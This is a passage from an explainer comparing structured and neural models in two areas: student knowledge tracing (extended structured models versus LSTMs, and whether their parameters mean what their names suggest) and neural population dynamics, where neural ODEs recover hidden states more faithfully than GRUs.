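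They also tried two other extensions. One lets students differ in ability, and the other groups similar exercises into skills automatically. With all three extensions, the structured model was about as accurate as the LSTM on average:

| Data | Extended structured model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Assistments (school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Engineering statics | 0.75 | 0.76 |
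| Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Other researchers also found a smaller gap than Piech and colleagues had. According to *Knowledge Tracing Machines* (2018), repeat experiments on versions of the Assistments data showed that some simpler statistical models could match the LSTM. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) concludes from similar work that the LSTM kept some advantage over the original four-parameter model.

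As with CaRT+ and rivers, experts matched the LSTM by identifying what the structured model lacked. Khajah and colleagues point out that this took knowledge of the subject and a separate solution for each weakness, whereas the LSTM needed neither.

The added parameters may not measure what they are named after. On Assistments, allowing for differences in ability also raised the score, and combining it with forgetting did no better than using either alone, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from actual forgetting. Khajah and colleagues mention that students may also make runs of mistakes because they are distracted for a while. A "forgetting rate" fitted to such data could partly measure attention. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* objects to automatic grouping for a related reason, which is that the model then reports on skills defined by a machine instead of skills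 a teacher would recognise. The paper therefore uses the original model, whose estimates of knowledge have a long record of predicting results on later tests.

The LSTM's state is still harder to use for teaching. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that nobody can read a student's mastery of a skill directly from it. The survey also reports that the LSTM's estimates can fail to reflect the student's latest answers and can be inconsistent from one step to the next. A tutor who wants to know which skill to practise may reasonably accept a loss of 0.03 on Assistments to avoid these problems.

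### When more flexibility gives clearer states

Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, found a case where a less constrained model was easier to interpret, contrary to what the examples above might suggest.

Neuroscientists record many neurons at once and suspect that a few hidden quantities drive them all. The researchers simulated systems with known hidden states to test whether networks could recover them. In the main test, three hidden states followed a mildly chaotic path and determined the firing rates of ten neurons. The networks received only the resulting spikes.

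They compared a GRU with a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, which learns how fast the state changes. In discrete steps, its update is

z(t) = z(t−1) + Δt × f(z(t−1))

This is the explicit Euler rule used for the draining store, with a neural network f replacing the known equation. The network has 128 hidden units regardless of the number of states. In a GRU, the number of units determines both the number of states and the complexity of the rule that updates them. With three states, the update rule has 899 parameters in a neural ODE and 36 in a GRU, based on the published equations.

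The researchers scored each model by the fraction of the variation in its states that the true states could explain. The neural ODE with three states scored 0.94. The GRU needed ten states to predict the neurons' activity equally well, and its score never exceeded 0.69, even with 50 states. The large GRUs predicted accurately by using extra dynamics that the real system didn't have.

The difference also affected fixed-point analysis. The three-state neural ODE had fixed points that behaved much like the true ones, while large GRUs added many directions in which the state decayed. A neuroscientist analysing such a GRU could mistake these added directions for a property of the brain.

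To find the cause, Versteeg and colleagues removed parts of the neural ODE one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced f with a simpler rule, and about as much when the network had to predict the whole new state instead of a change to the old one. So the successful model combined flexibility with the assumption that each state should be close to the one before.

The update rule was flexible, and the number of states stayed small. If the rule is too simple, a model can need extra states to reproduce the behaviour it leaves out, and those states have no counterpart in the real system. The same could happen in a river model with a rigid outflow formula, where a second store might only correct the shape of the first one's outflow.

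The neural ODE's states are still unlabelled. The score allows any stretching or mixing of the true states, so one learned state could be the sum of two real ones. The function f is also as hard to interpret as any other neural network. In real recordings the right number of states is unknown, and on another simulated system with three states, models with five or ten predicted more accurately. The simulated systems also ran without outside input, whereas a brain area constantly receives signals from other areas. Versteeg and colleagues warn that such input makes it difficult to tell which changes it causes and which come from the system's own dynamics.
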